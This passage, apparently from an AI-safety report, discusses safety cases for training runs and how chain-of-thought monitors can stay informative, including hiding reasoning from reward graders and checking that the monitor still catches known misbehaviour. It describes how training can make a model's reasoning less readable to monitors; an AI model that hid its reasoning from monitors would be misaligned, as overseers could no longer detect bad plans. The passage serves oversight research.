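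Developers could set out the argument for a training run in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for training would have to cover both what the model can reach while it learns and what the finished model will do.

The safety case would also have to explain why the monitors should stay informative under the pressure of training. For example, developers could hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that set rewards in reinforcement learning. The graders then can't directly reward reasoning for looking harmless, so the chain of thought stays more useful to a separate monitor. However, they also can't penalise a bad plan that appears only in the reasoning, and training on outputs alone can still make the reasoning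 less informative. The safety case would therefore need regular evidence that the monitor still detects known misbehaviour, and a rule for stopping the run if it does not.
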